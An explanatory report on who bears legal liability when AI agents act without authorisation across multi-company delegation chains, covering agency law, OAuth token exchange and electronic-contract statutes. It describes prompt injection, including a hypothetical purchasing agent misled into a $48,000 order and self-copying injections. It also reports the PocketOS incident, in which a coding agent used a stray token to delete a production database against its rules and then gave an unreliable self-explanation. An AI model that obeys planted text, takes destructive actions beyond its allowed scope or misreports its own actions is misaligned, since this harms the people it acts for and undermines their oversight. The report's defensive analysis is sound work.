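# Legal responsibility for unauthorised actions by AI agents that work across several systems

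## AI agents, delegation chains and the question of who pays

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as searching the web, changing a database, sending an email or paying a supplier. When it does something its user never allowed, a person or company has to bear the resulting loss, because nobody can sue software. Often several people or companies could be held responsible. A delegation chain is the sequence of people, AI agents and tools through which a task and the permission to do it pass, and it may run through half a dozen firms' systems before anything goes wrong.

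Most of the law that settles such cases is older than the technology. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that issues statements on English law and new technology, concluded in July 2026 that English private law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. In Singapore, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than twenty members of the legal community. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports that most of them thought contract and negligence could handle many cases, but that they expected claimants to have real trouble proving what had happened. In the United States the question "remains unsettled", the law firm FKKS wrote in June 2026. The European Union has legislated on part of the question through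 a directive on defective products, which covers AI systems put on the market after 9 December 2026.

### AI agents and legal agents

AI agents still had no settled legal definition at the end of 2025, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 peer-reviewed papers. IMDA's working group instead described agents by their common features: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, breaks the goal into smaller tasks and picks a tool for each. The tools are usually ordinary code that runs a database query or sends a request to another system. If one approach fails, the model can try another, and it may take many steps before a person looks at any of them.

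Engineers have long used "software agent" for simpler programs, such as those that trade shares or manage bids. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that these older programs have a finite set of possible responses, even if it is too large to test in full, and that an engineer can analyse the program to find an error. A language model can produce any sentence, so no such set exists, and the person who starts the program cannot know everything it might do. IMDA cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards, and another AI agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

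In law, the word "agent" has a different and much older meaning. A legal agent is a person or company with power to act for another, the principal, such as an employee who negotiates a purchase or a broker who sells a house. The usual American definition comes from § 1.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of case law by the American Law Institute that courts treat as authoritative. Under that definition, the principal must show assent to the legal agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent must consent.

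Legal agency requires control, and hoping to benefit from someone's actions is not enough. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott gives the example of *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), in which a woman sued over a website message that accused her of owning looted paintings. The site's commercial sponsor had given the operator $8,000 but had no right to control what the operator published, so the operator was not its legal agent and the sponsor was not liable for the message.

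When the conditions for legal agency are met, an agent's acts can change the principal's own legal position, for instance by making a contract in the principal's name. In return, the agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and the principal can dismiss or sue an agent who falls short. Desai and Riedl distinguish this legal agent, who extends the principal's legal personality, from an agent in computer science, which is a tool that adds to what its user can do. An AI agent that places orders by email has not consented to anything and has no salary or savings to lose, even though it may look just like a purchasing clerk to a supplier.

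### Why the software cannot be liable

Agency law applies only to persons. Section 1.04 of the Restatement defines a person as an individual, a government body, or an organisation or other entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. Under comment e to that section, quoted in Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

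DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, compares a program to a typewriter or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user faces the same consequences under agency law as with any other broken tool. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee caused the harm while on a "frolic", meaning private business outside the scope of the job. A program's user cannot make this argument, because software has no private business.

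Calling the program an instrument still doesn't settle who pays. Whether the owner of a faulty fax machine is liable for a resulting loss depends on what the owner promised, how careful the owner was and who made the machine, which are matters for contract, negligence and product liability. Comment e also assumes that the person using the program can be identified. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, explains why this assumption fits AI agents poorly. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer adds further instructions and a user types a request. All of them influence what the program does, and for safety reasons the developer's instructions can override the user's.

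Powell, writing as a law student, argued that the comment was already out of date. Its drafters called programs instruments only "[a]t present", and the article they relied on concerned programs that simply follow their internal programming. In Powell's view, systems that can cope with unforeseen events are different in kind, and the law should recognise them as persons. If it will not do so directly, someone could set up a limited liability company with no human members and put the software in control.

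So far courts and legislators have not let companies shift liability onto their AI systems. Desai and Riedl warn that legal personhood for software would bring liability shields with it and so erode accountability. Air Canada has already tried a similar argument. Its chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could get a discount, and the airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline liable. The decision is weak authority for cases where an AI agent spends money, because it is a small-claims ruling from one Canadian province and the chatbot only gave information. In California, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm",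 as FKKS explains.

A company that supplies software can be a legal agent even though the software itself can't. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers that used its software to screen job applicants.

Scholars disagree about how much further agency law can help. Kolt (2026) uses it to identify what can go wrong when people give discretion to AI agents that know things their users do not. Kolt doubts, however, that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on software whose decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl are more hopeful, mainly because they look to engineering for the remedy, noting that the interfaces through which one system accepts requests from another already restrict what an AI agent can do there.

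### Who is in the chain

IMDA's paper sorts the people and companies around an AI agent into seven categories.

| Actor | Part in the chain | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Makes the AI model that plans and picks tools | Training, safety tests, limits built into the model |
| Tool provider | Supplies the tools that the AI agent calls | The tool's code and security, and who may use it |
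| Platform provider | Runs a platform on which others build AI agents | Terms of use, which models and applications it hosts |
| System provider | Builds the AI agent and supplies it to others | Standing instructions, choice of tools, approval steps |
| Deployer | Puts the AI agent to work for its own business | The data and permissions it gets, human oversight |
| End user | Gives the AI agent its tasks | Requests, approvals, monitoring |
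| Third party | Feels the effects | Very little beyond seeking a remedy afterwards |

These are rough types, and one company can fill several roles. For example, a model developer may also sell an assistant to the public. The working group's annex divides them further, adding, for example, firms that supply or run the "orchestration layer", which routes each step of a job to a model or tool.

The model developer has the most influence over how the model behaves but knows the least about how it will be used, while the deployer and the end user know the task but cannot alter the model. The group thought that responsibility should generally follow control, access to information and closeness to the end user. This is a reasonable principle, but the three factors can point to different companies in the same case.

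Suppose a small firm lets its AI purchasing agent spend up to $5,000 with approved suppliers. The purchasing agent asks another company's AI sourcing agent for offers, and the reply contains a planted instruction written so that an AI agent will treat it as a command (a technique called prompt injection). The purchasing agent then uses a stored payment credential, a token that the payment system accepts as proof of permission, to order $48,000 of non-returnable stock. The firm resells the stock for $18,000, losing $30,000.

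The firm here is both the deployer and the principal. The company with the sourcing agent is also a deployer, and may have its own model developer, system provider and tool providers. Most of the seven roles can therefore occur twice, and the firm may have no contract with any of the companies on the sourcing side.

### Three meanings of "unauthorised"

Most people would call the $48,000 order unauthorised, but lawyers use the word in at least three senses, and an act can be unauthorised in one sense but not another.

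The order certainly went against the principal's instructions, so under agency law it fell outside actual authority. A legal agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act as it does, even if the principal never specified the act. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant whose boss hands over a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when the post would have cost $75. Nobody approved the $150, but the assistant could reasonably think it was allowed. That reasoning cannot justify an order for nearly ten times a stated limit.

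The test fits software badly because it depends on what the legal agent reasonably believed. For an AI agent, FKKS suggests looking instead at what the user did. The user's commands and settings would be evidence of express authority, and a habit of letting the AI agent do a certain kind of task without stepping in would be evidence of implied authority. A firm that had repeatedly allowed $7,000 orders would have a weaker case that its $5,000 limit made such orders unauthorised.

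"Unauthorised" can also mean against the wishes of the owner of the computer system that the AI agent enters. The AI company Perplexity offered a shopping agent that logged in to Amazon accounts at the account holders' request. In March 2026 a federal district court found that it did so "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated that order in August. It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September. Amazon's customers wanted the agent to act for them, but Amazon did not want it there.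 The purchasing example is the reverse if the seller's system was open to orders from anyone, because the firm objected to the purchase but the seller did not object to the visit.

Finally, an act may be unauthorised in the sense that it does not legally bind the principal. An act that breaks the principal's instructions can still be binding. Under the rule of apparent authority, the principal may have to honour a contract if its own conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that the act was allowed. The firm can therefore prove that it set a limit of $5,000 and still owe $48,000 under the contract.

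### Who has lost

As the facts stand, the firm, as principal, has lost $30,000. It wants to recover the money from the seller, the payment provider, the company that supplied the purchasing agent or the company that ran the sourcing agent. It has contracts with some of these, and their terms may well limit what it can recover.

The seller who dealt with the AI agent received an order and a payment, and may have known nothing of the limit or the planted text. If the law lets the firm undo the purchase, the seller has to refund $48,000 for goods that fetched $18,000 on resale. Much of the loss then moves to the seller, even though the AI agent's behaviour is the same.

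IMDA's working group built its main hypothetical around outsiders, people who have no contract with anyone in the chain. Alice has told her personal assistant, an AI agent supplied by Company Y, to ask her before any high-impact action. She instructs it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Her details are in a document held by a cloud provider, Z, whose service is down for maintenance at that hour. With Alice asleep and the class likely to fill up, the assistant hacks into Z's servers to get the document. This disrupts Z's service and exposes other people's files, and some of those people later lose money to identity theft.

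Company Y's terms of use make Alice responsible for whatever the assistant does. The victims of the identity theft never agreed to those terms. Under the doctrine of privity, a contract ordinarily binds and benefits only its parties, so the victims also cannot enforce any promise about safety that Y or the model developer made to somebody else. They have to rely on tort, which covers civil wrongs outside contract, or on a statute. Z is harder to classify because it was hosting Alice's document and AI agents were already using its systems. The group counted Z as a third party but left open whether a business in that position should have to guard against AI agents in particular.

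## How permission passes from one system to the next

In the purchasing example, the firm told its AI agent to spend no more than $5,000, but the payment system accepted an order for $48,000. Tracing an ordinary purchase from one system to the next shows how the limit can be lost.

### One request, four systems

An employee signs in to the purchasing agent's website, and the sign-in system authenticates her (checks who she is). She then types an instruction to restock packaging from an approved supplier for up to $5,000. The instruction goes to the AI model as text, and the sign-in system never receives it.

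The purchasing agent now needs access to the firm's account with an ordering service. Many services arrange this through OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where people choose whether an app may use their account. The employee clicks to approve, and the service's authorisation server, the program that issues permissions, gives the purchasing agent a token. The server has information about the account, the app and the kinds of access requested, but not about packaging or the $5,000.

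Engineers call those kinds of access "scopes". A scope is a short label, such as "email" or "profile", and each service decides what its labels mean. The token is usually a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it, with no further proof of identity.

Next, the AI model produces a request to place an order, with an item, a quantity and a price. Ordinary software attaches the token and sends the request to the ordering service. The service can check that the token is valid and that its scopes cover placing orders, but not whether the order fits the employee's task or whether the idea for it came from her or from a web page the model had just read.

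The ordering service then sends a payment request to a payment service. If the request uses the ordering service's own credential, it identifies the ordering service but may contain nothing about the employee. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, finds that a service at the end of such a chain "often sees only the credential holder".

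### What a token can record about the chain

Token exchange, a standard defined in *RFC 8693* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, can carry more of this information forward. The ordering service sends the token it received to an authorisation server and gets back a new one to use at the payment service. The request must include a token for the party the service is acting for, and may include a second token that identifies the acting party. The service can also ask for narrower scopes. The new token can be very short-lived, lasting a minute in the standard's main example.

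The new token can be used for impersonation or delegation. An impersonation token names only the employee, so the payment service cannot distinguish the ordering service from her. In a delegation token, the employee remains the subject, and a field called "act", short for actor, names the ordering service as the party acting for her. If the request passes through more services, the act fields nest inside one another, with the earliest actor innermost. The standard describes the acting party as, "in a sense", an agent for the other party, using "agent" in its engineering sense.

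The nested history has little effect on whether a request is allowed. Jones and colleagues tell the receiving system to consider only the token's main contents and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as "informational only". So a payment service that follows the standard will not refuse a payment on the grounds that an unfamiliar company handled the request two steps earlier. The act field identifies parties but does not record what the employee asked for. The authorisation server can also choose not to issue a token that names both parties.

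The effect of withdrawing permission is also uncertain. Each exchange is a one-off event, and the standard does not generally require that cancelling one token also cancels the tokens derived from it. If a firm withdraws its purchasing agent's permission, a token further down the chain may still work until it expires.

Engineers are still trying to fill these gaps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026) notes that existing standards offer no consistent way to show delegated actors across different types of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, June 2026) proposes common rules, which RFC 8693 lacks, for preserving and checking the path through successive exchanges. Both proposals are still drafts. For now, whether a token identifies every company in the chain depends on how each company set up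 its systems.

### Why technical permission is wider than actual authority

A token may let its holder write to an account even though the user wanted only one purchase. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as "files.read" does not specify the task, the relevant documents, the number of uses or when the job ends. A user who tells an AI agent to "triage these tickets" gives it a goal and leaves the model to work out the steps. To enforce the user's wishes, a system would need what the survey calls an authorization envelope, a machine-readable statement that sets out the permitted operations, objects, recipients and time, and how far the AI agent may pass the task on.

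Some newer formats can state permission more precisely. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can attach the details of a particular transaction, and signed payment mandates do something similar for purchases. Someone still has to turn an ordinary request into exact limits, and the survey treats that as unsolved.

A scope is therefore poor evidence of actual authority. A key that opens every room in a building does not give an employee permission to use every room. Handing out such a key may still count against the firm on other issues, such as whether it was careful.

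Sometimes a deployer cannot get a credential with narrower permissions. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, explains that anyone with the connection string for a Prisma Postgres database can read and write all of it, because users cannot restrict the credential to certain tables or to reading. A deployer that gives an AI agent this string to look up sales figures also lets it overwrite them. If several people and programs share a credential, the service also cannot tell them apart.

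Credentials are also sometimes stolen. In October 2026 an attacker broke into Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the attacker obtained and decrypted the stored settings of at most about 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total. According to Datta, such settings often contain database passwords and keys to other companies' services, and some developers reported unexpected use of their OpenAI and Anthropic keys. If a key is a bearer credential, which anyone who holds it can use, a thief's request looks to the receiving company just like one from its customer.

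### Confused deputies and planted instructions

Someone who lacks a permission can also get a program that has it to use it for them, without ever obtaining the program's credential. In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy called this the confused deputy problem. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which could write to a directory that its users could not. A user named the billing file in that directory as the place for some output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

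AI agents are prone to the same mistake because they hold a deployer's credentials, act for users and read text written by strangers. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an AI agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the job was only to read. The second agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify the caller's identity but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

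The text in that email is a prompt injection. Such attacks work because a model receives its user's request, its standing instructions and the documents it reads as one body of text, with no enforced boundary between them. Most research looks for ways to stop the model obeying the injected text. The survey instead treats injection as a failure of authorisation, arguing that the damage depends more on what the AI agent has the power to do when it reads the text than on how clever the text is. A planted order to buy stock achieves little against an AI agent that can only read web pages, but such an order cost the firm $30,000 in the purchasing example.

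The survey describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an injected malicious instruction copied itself from one connected AI agent to the next. Injected text can also remain in an AI agent's memory and take effect in a later session, perhaps during a different task. Whoever wrote the injected text may have no connection with the account that the AI agent eventually uses, which makes that person hard to find and sue.

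Filters and better training make models less likely to obey planted instructions. Surapani and colleagues argue that a failure rate of a few per cent is too high for irreversible actions, because an attacker can try again. They prefer designs that enforce limits outside the model. One such system, CaMeL, works out the permitted sequence of steps from the user's request, so text the model reads later cannot change it.

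Instructions can get lost between AI agents without any attacker. Suppose the employee's main AI agent tells another to "order the packaging", but leaves out the $5,000 limit and the list of approved suppliers. The second AI agent has a valid credential and follows the instruction it received. The survey calls this the transitive delegation problem: each step passes its technical check, but the final act is no longer tied to what the user allowed. Permission can also become out of date, for instance if the employee changes her mind while the token is still valid. In such a case there is no hacker to blame, so any claim the firm brings has to be against another company in the chain.

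### Deciding permission action by action

Surapani and colleagues argue that systems should decide whether an AI agent has permission each time it tries to use a tool, rather than rely on a broad grant made at the start. Under this approach, the model only proposes an action. A separate program, called a policy enforcement point, compares the proposal with what the user delegated and can block it. A written instruction telling the model to avoid dangerous actions does not count as such a check, because the model may not follow it.

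A permission check close to the model can use more information about the task than one at the database or bank account, but it is easier to bypass. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms already let a deployer restrict which tools or services an AI agent can use, but they do not test whether a particular call serves the user's task. The survey recommends checks at several points, with a person approving payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

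Checking each action separately also has weaknesses. An agent that is allowed to read a sensitive file and to send email can leak the file by emailing it. A limit of $5,000 per order would allow ten orders of $4,800. People asked for too many approvals start to click without reading. These are reasons to check the sequence as well as each step and to save human approval for serious actions, as the survey recommends. The survey found few documented systems that reliably let a person trace what an AI agent did, keep it within what they had delegated and contest the result.

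### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental businesses and kept its data with Railway. A coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that its customers relied on. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the detail comes from two sources with opposing interests. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and a Railway engineer, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, replied with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

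According to Crane, the coding agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single deletion command, which Railway's system carried out immediately, in nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and its backups seemed to be gone as well.

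PocketOS had given the coding agent rules against destructive actions. The one Crane quotes bars irreversible commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asks for them. But the company had also left a powerful token where the agent could reach it. When critics said that PocketOS had allowed too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", Information Age reports. He has a good case that the agent lacked actual authority to delete, given the token's purpose and the rules. His answer does not address whether leaving the token there was careless.

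Railway had issued a token that covered everything in the account. Railway kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but it immediately erased any that a program deleted by sending a command directly. Crane complained that nothing had warned him how much the token could do, and that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it gave full control. Abdelwahab answered that customers could already choose tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

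The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes work only within a particular workspace or project. He mentions detailed control over kinds of action only for Railway's OAuth system, which is designed for outside apps acting for a user. He does not say that Crane could have created a command-line token limited to managing domains.

Crane quotes Anysphere's documentation for Cursor as advertising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop actions that would damage a production environment. Information Age gives PocketOS's and Railway's versions of events but no response from Anysphere or Anthropic.

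Crane published his post before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and he had contacted lawyers and spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware. Good Morning America reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the data was recovered 30 minutes after they got in touch. Railway had kept separate disaster backups, and Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Any claim for damages would therefore concern the disruption and the repair work, rather than three months of lost records.

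Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and used an old route into Railway's system that lacked the delay on deletions. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that volumes deleted through that route would now stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted on the website already did.

Crane also published what he called the coding agent's confession. When asked to explain itself, the agent had listed the rules it had broken and written that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A language model can generate a plausible explanation that doesn't match what produced the command, so the text is weak evidence of the cause.

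### The facts a court would still need

Railway received a command to delete a particular volume, with a valid token from a known account. Its system responded as it would have to a developer's own script. This is good evidence that the command had technical permission. The command didn't show that the coding agent was supposed to be working on a test system, or that Crane had created the token to manage domains. To prove those facts, PocketOS would need its instructions to the coding agent, its project files and testimony from the people involved.

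The same is true of chains involving more companies. A full set of tokens may show which account each system used, which scopes applied and, if every company recorded it, who was acting for whom. It will not show whether the model followed instructions from its user or from a stranger's text. That requires a record of what the model read. Many organisations cannot even identify the user. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% could trace AI agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. Whether such logs would persuade a court is a separate question of proof.

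*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the protocols connecting AI agents can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not whether anyone validly gave it legal authority or who is responsible for what it did. In the PocketOS case, the record of the command cannot settle whether PocketOS should have stored the token more safely, whether Railway should have warned its customer or delayed the deletion, or whether Anysphere had promised a safeguard that failed. The answers depend on the companies' contracts and on how much care the law required of each company.

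## Contracts the AI agent was not authorised to make

The payment system accepted the $48,000 order because the purchasing agent presented a valid credential, but that does not settle whether the firm owes the seller the money. A court could borrow the rules for legal agents and ask whether the purchasing agent had authority to buy. It could instead treat the purchasing agent as a tool, which would make the order the firm's own act, as if an employee had typed it. Electronic-commerce statutes take the second approach. The firm will often have to pay under either approach, but the outcomes can differ when the seller had reason to doubt the order or had never dealt with the firm before.

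### Actual authority

A legal agent has actual authority if, when acting, they reasonably believe that the principal wants them to act that way (section 2.01, as printed in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006). A seller who relies on this rule has to prove what the principal communicated, that the legal agent held this belief, and that the belief was reasonable.

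Authority can be express, as in a written instruction, or implied, like an assistant's authority to choose a more expensive courier. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), a legal agent that pays $150 for a delivery when its limit is $100 has exceeded its authority and has to pay the extra $50 itself.

Since an AI agent has no beliefs to examine, a court could ask what a competent human assistant would have understood from the same instructions. Such an assistant would clearly not have thought they authorised the $48,000 order. The planted text does not change this result, because it came from a stranger and only the principal's own communications count.

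Cases without a stated limit are harder. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A user who asks for eggs probably implies "at the best price", but during a bird flu outbreak even the best price may be high, and the user may no longer want the eggs.

If a human agent ignores a spending limit, the firm can normally recover the overspend from that person. The seller can normally sue the person too, because the law treats anyone who deals on another's behalf as promising that they have authority to do so. An AI agent cannot pay either of them, so the loss stays with the firm or the seller unless one of them has a claim against another company.

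### Apparent authority

Sellers rarely see a user's instructions, so they will more often rely on apparent authority. Under § 2.03 of the Restatement, the principal is bound if the third party reasonably believes that the actor has authority and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that actual authority depends on the legal agent's reasonable belief, while apparent authority depends on the third party's. The fact that software has no beliefs therefore matters much less for apparent authority.

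The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency* is stricter than the Restatement's definition. The claimant must prove that the principal caused the belief, that the claimant relied on it to its detriment, and that this reliance was reasonably justified. The alleged agent's own acts are never enough, so if an AI agent tells a seller that it may spend $50,000, the seller must also show that the firm did something to support that statement.

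Giving an AI agent a credential is weak evidence of apparent authority. Riedl and Desai list the usual signs of a human's authority, such as a job title, business card or email signature, which a principal lets other people see. A seller dealing with an AI agent may see only that a payment went through, which suggests that the buyer has access to a funded account. The law firm Venable similarly argues in *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* that an AI system's access and permissions may inform the analysis of authority without setting the limits of a company's liability.

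The seller has a better case if it has dealt with the firm directly. If the firm opened a trade account, registered the purchasing agent as a buyer and paid for its earlier orders without complaint, the seller could reasonably conclude from the firm's own conduct that it would honour the next order too. A customer-facing role is even stronger evidence, because a company that puts an AI agent on its website to quote prices or take bookings invites the public to deal with that agent. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. explained in 1891 that a principal who employs an agent leads the public to understand that the agent has certain powers.

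The seller's belief must also be reasonable. A seller that knew of the $5,000 limit could not rely on apparent authority for a $48,000 order, whether it learned of the limit from an email or from a machine-readable mandate attached to the order. A seller that had planted the instruction itself clearly could not rely on it either. If the seller did not know of the limit, a court would look for warning signs, such as an order ten times larger than any before it or a price far from the market rate. But few wholesalers would be suspicious of a single large order for packaging at a normal price.

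A language model can respond differently to the same request on different days. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that when results vary, "neither principals nor counterparties can confidently infer authority". As errors caused by this variation become better known, a court might expect a seller to confirm an unusually large order before shipping it.

A firm may still be bound by an AI agent's contracts after cancelling the agent's permission. Under § 3.11, apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. A firm that switches off its purchasing agent should therefore tell its regular suppliers, particularly since an access token further down the chain may still work.

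English law has a similar doctrine. *You're Only Liable Twice*, an article from Technology's Legal Edge, warns that apparent authority can be difficult for a principal to disprove. It treats whether an AI agent can bind its principal as an open question in England.

### Estoppel and ratification

Under § 2.05, a person who never represented that the actor had authority can still be liable by estoppel. The third party must have justifiably changed its position to its detriment because it believed the transaction was on that person's account. It must also show that the person either caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it.

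The estoppel test applies quite easily to software because it concerns only the conduct of the two parties. A seller that has shipped $48,000 of goods has changed its position. It could argue that the firm was careless to leave an uncapped payment credential with an AI agent that reads strangers' messages. The firm would answer that the carelessness caused the order but not the seller's belief about whose order it was. The seller's argument is stronger if the firm received an order confirmation and ignored it. A seller that has not shipped anything or turned away another buyer cannot use estoppel, though it may still be able to rely on apparent authority.

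A principal can ratify an unauthorised act after it has happened. DeMott's *Ratification* describes this as a one-sided expression of assent that binds the principal as if the agent had had actual authority from the start. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of all the relevant events. A firm that keeps an order because it believes an employee placed it does not meet that standard. If the firm learns that a planted instruction caused the order and keeps the goods anyway because prices have risen, it has probably ratified the contract.

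Ratification faces a technical obstacle when a program performed the act. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a case about an unlawful advertising text message. The plaintiff argued that five companies had ratified the message, but the court held that they could not ratify the act of a business that had not been their agent. Under the Restatement's comments, a computer program cannot be an agent, so on a strict reading a firm could never ratify what its AI agent did. A court could avoid that odd result by treating the firm's decision to keep the goods as the firm's own acceptance of the contract.

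### Whether agency law should apply at all

Riedl and Desai do not regard software as a legal agent, but they think agency law is a useful guide. Courts have applied it for centuries to assistants whose instructions are incomplete. It also protects third parties, whom the standard computer-science model of an agent and its user leaves out. They argue that sellers would stop dealing with agents if principals could keep the good bargains and reject the bad ones. They want developers to train AI agents to be loyal to their users and to disclose whom they are acting for. They also expect existing safeguards, such as logins, credit limits and chargebacks (reversals of card payments), to catch many mistakes. However, logins and credit limits would not have stopped the order in the purchasing example, which carried a valid credential and was within the firm's means.

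*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that the analogy between AI agents and legal agents is misleading, because it is often unclear who the principal is. If a traveller asks an airline's AI agent to book a flight for under $300, the traveller is the third party, even though the software seems to be working for them. A coding tool that updates its user's blog acts under the user's own name, so no agency relationship arises. When a literary agency uses AI agents to pitch manuscripts, the agency is the writer's legal agent. The paper concludes that only the company providing the service could plausibly be a legal agent, that it would then be responsible for everything its AI agents do, and that providers will probably use their terms of service to reduce their duties.

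These objections are strongest when applied to what an AI agent's provider owes its user. They matter less to a seller who wants to hold the user to a contract, because apparent authority depends on the user's conduct and the seller's belief, not on loyalty. According to IMDA, Singapore's working group considered agency law only briefly before turning to contract and tort.

### The AI agent as a tool

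American legislators had already taken a different approach to simpler software. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. The Act calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent", but the official comments describe it as a tool of the person who uses it, and that person is generally responsible for the results.

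Section 14 deals with whether there is a contract. In the version in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, electronic agents can form one "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A firm therefore cannot escape the $48,000 order merely because nobody there knew about it.

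Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which the seller can prove in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The comments count the output of a person's electronic agent as that person's act. However, their example is a computer that orders stock "within particular parameters", and the $48,000 order broke the most important one. The comments also allow a defence of fraud or forgery, and recognise that a business may claim a hacker intervened. That defence fits well when a thief steals a credential and places an order from another computer. It is harder to apply when a stranger plants text that misdirects the firm's own software, because the firm's tool did send the order.

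The drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming. They noted that future systems might act autonomously, and that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to recognise the new abilities, but they did not say how responsibility should change.

Section 10 gives limited relief for errors in transmission. If the parties agreed on a security procedure and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, can also avoid its effect if the system gave no chance to correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return what they received and have had no benefit from it. Neither rule obviously helps the firm, because its order reached the seller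 exactly as the purchasing agent sent it, and the software, not an individual, made the error. The Act leaves such errors to the ordinary law of mistake. An agreed procedure might still help the firm if it could persuade a court that section 10 covers this kind of error. If the seller and the firm had agreed to confirm every order above $5,000 by telephone, a seller that skipped the call would also struggle to show that it had acted reasonably.

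### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law expressly covers systems that behave unpredictably, but it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that the Commonwealth has since produced its own Model Law on Digital Trade, partly to help members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts.

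Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed a procedure for attributing automated actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. The guide suggests considering, among other things, who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who stood to benefit. In the purchasing example, these factors all point to the firm, even if another company hosts the software. The firm cannot disown the order solely because the outcome was unexpected.

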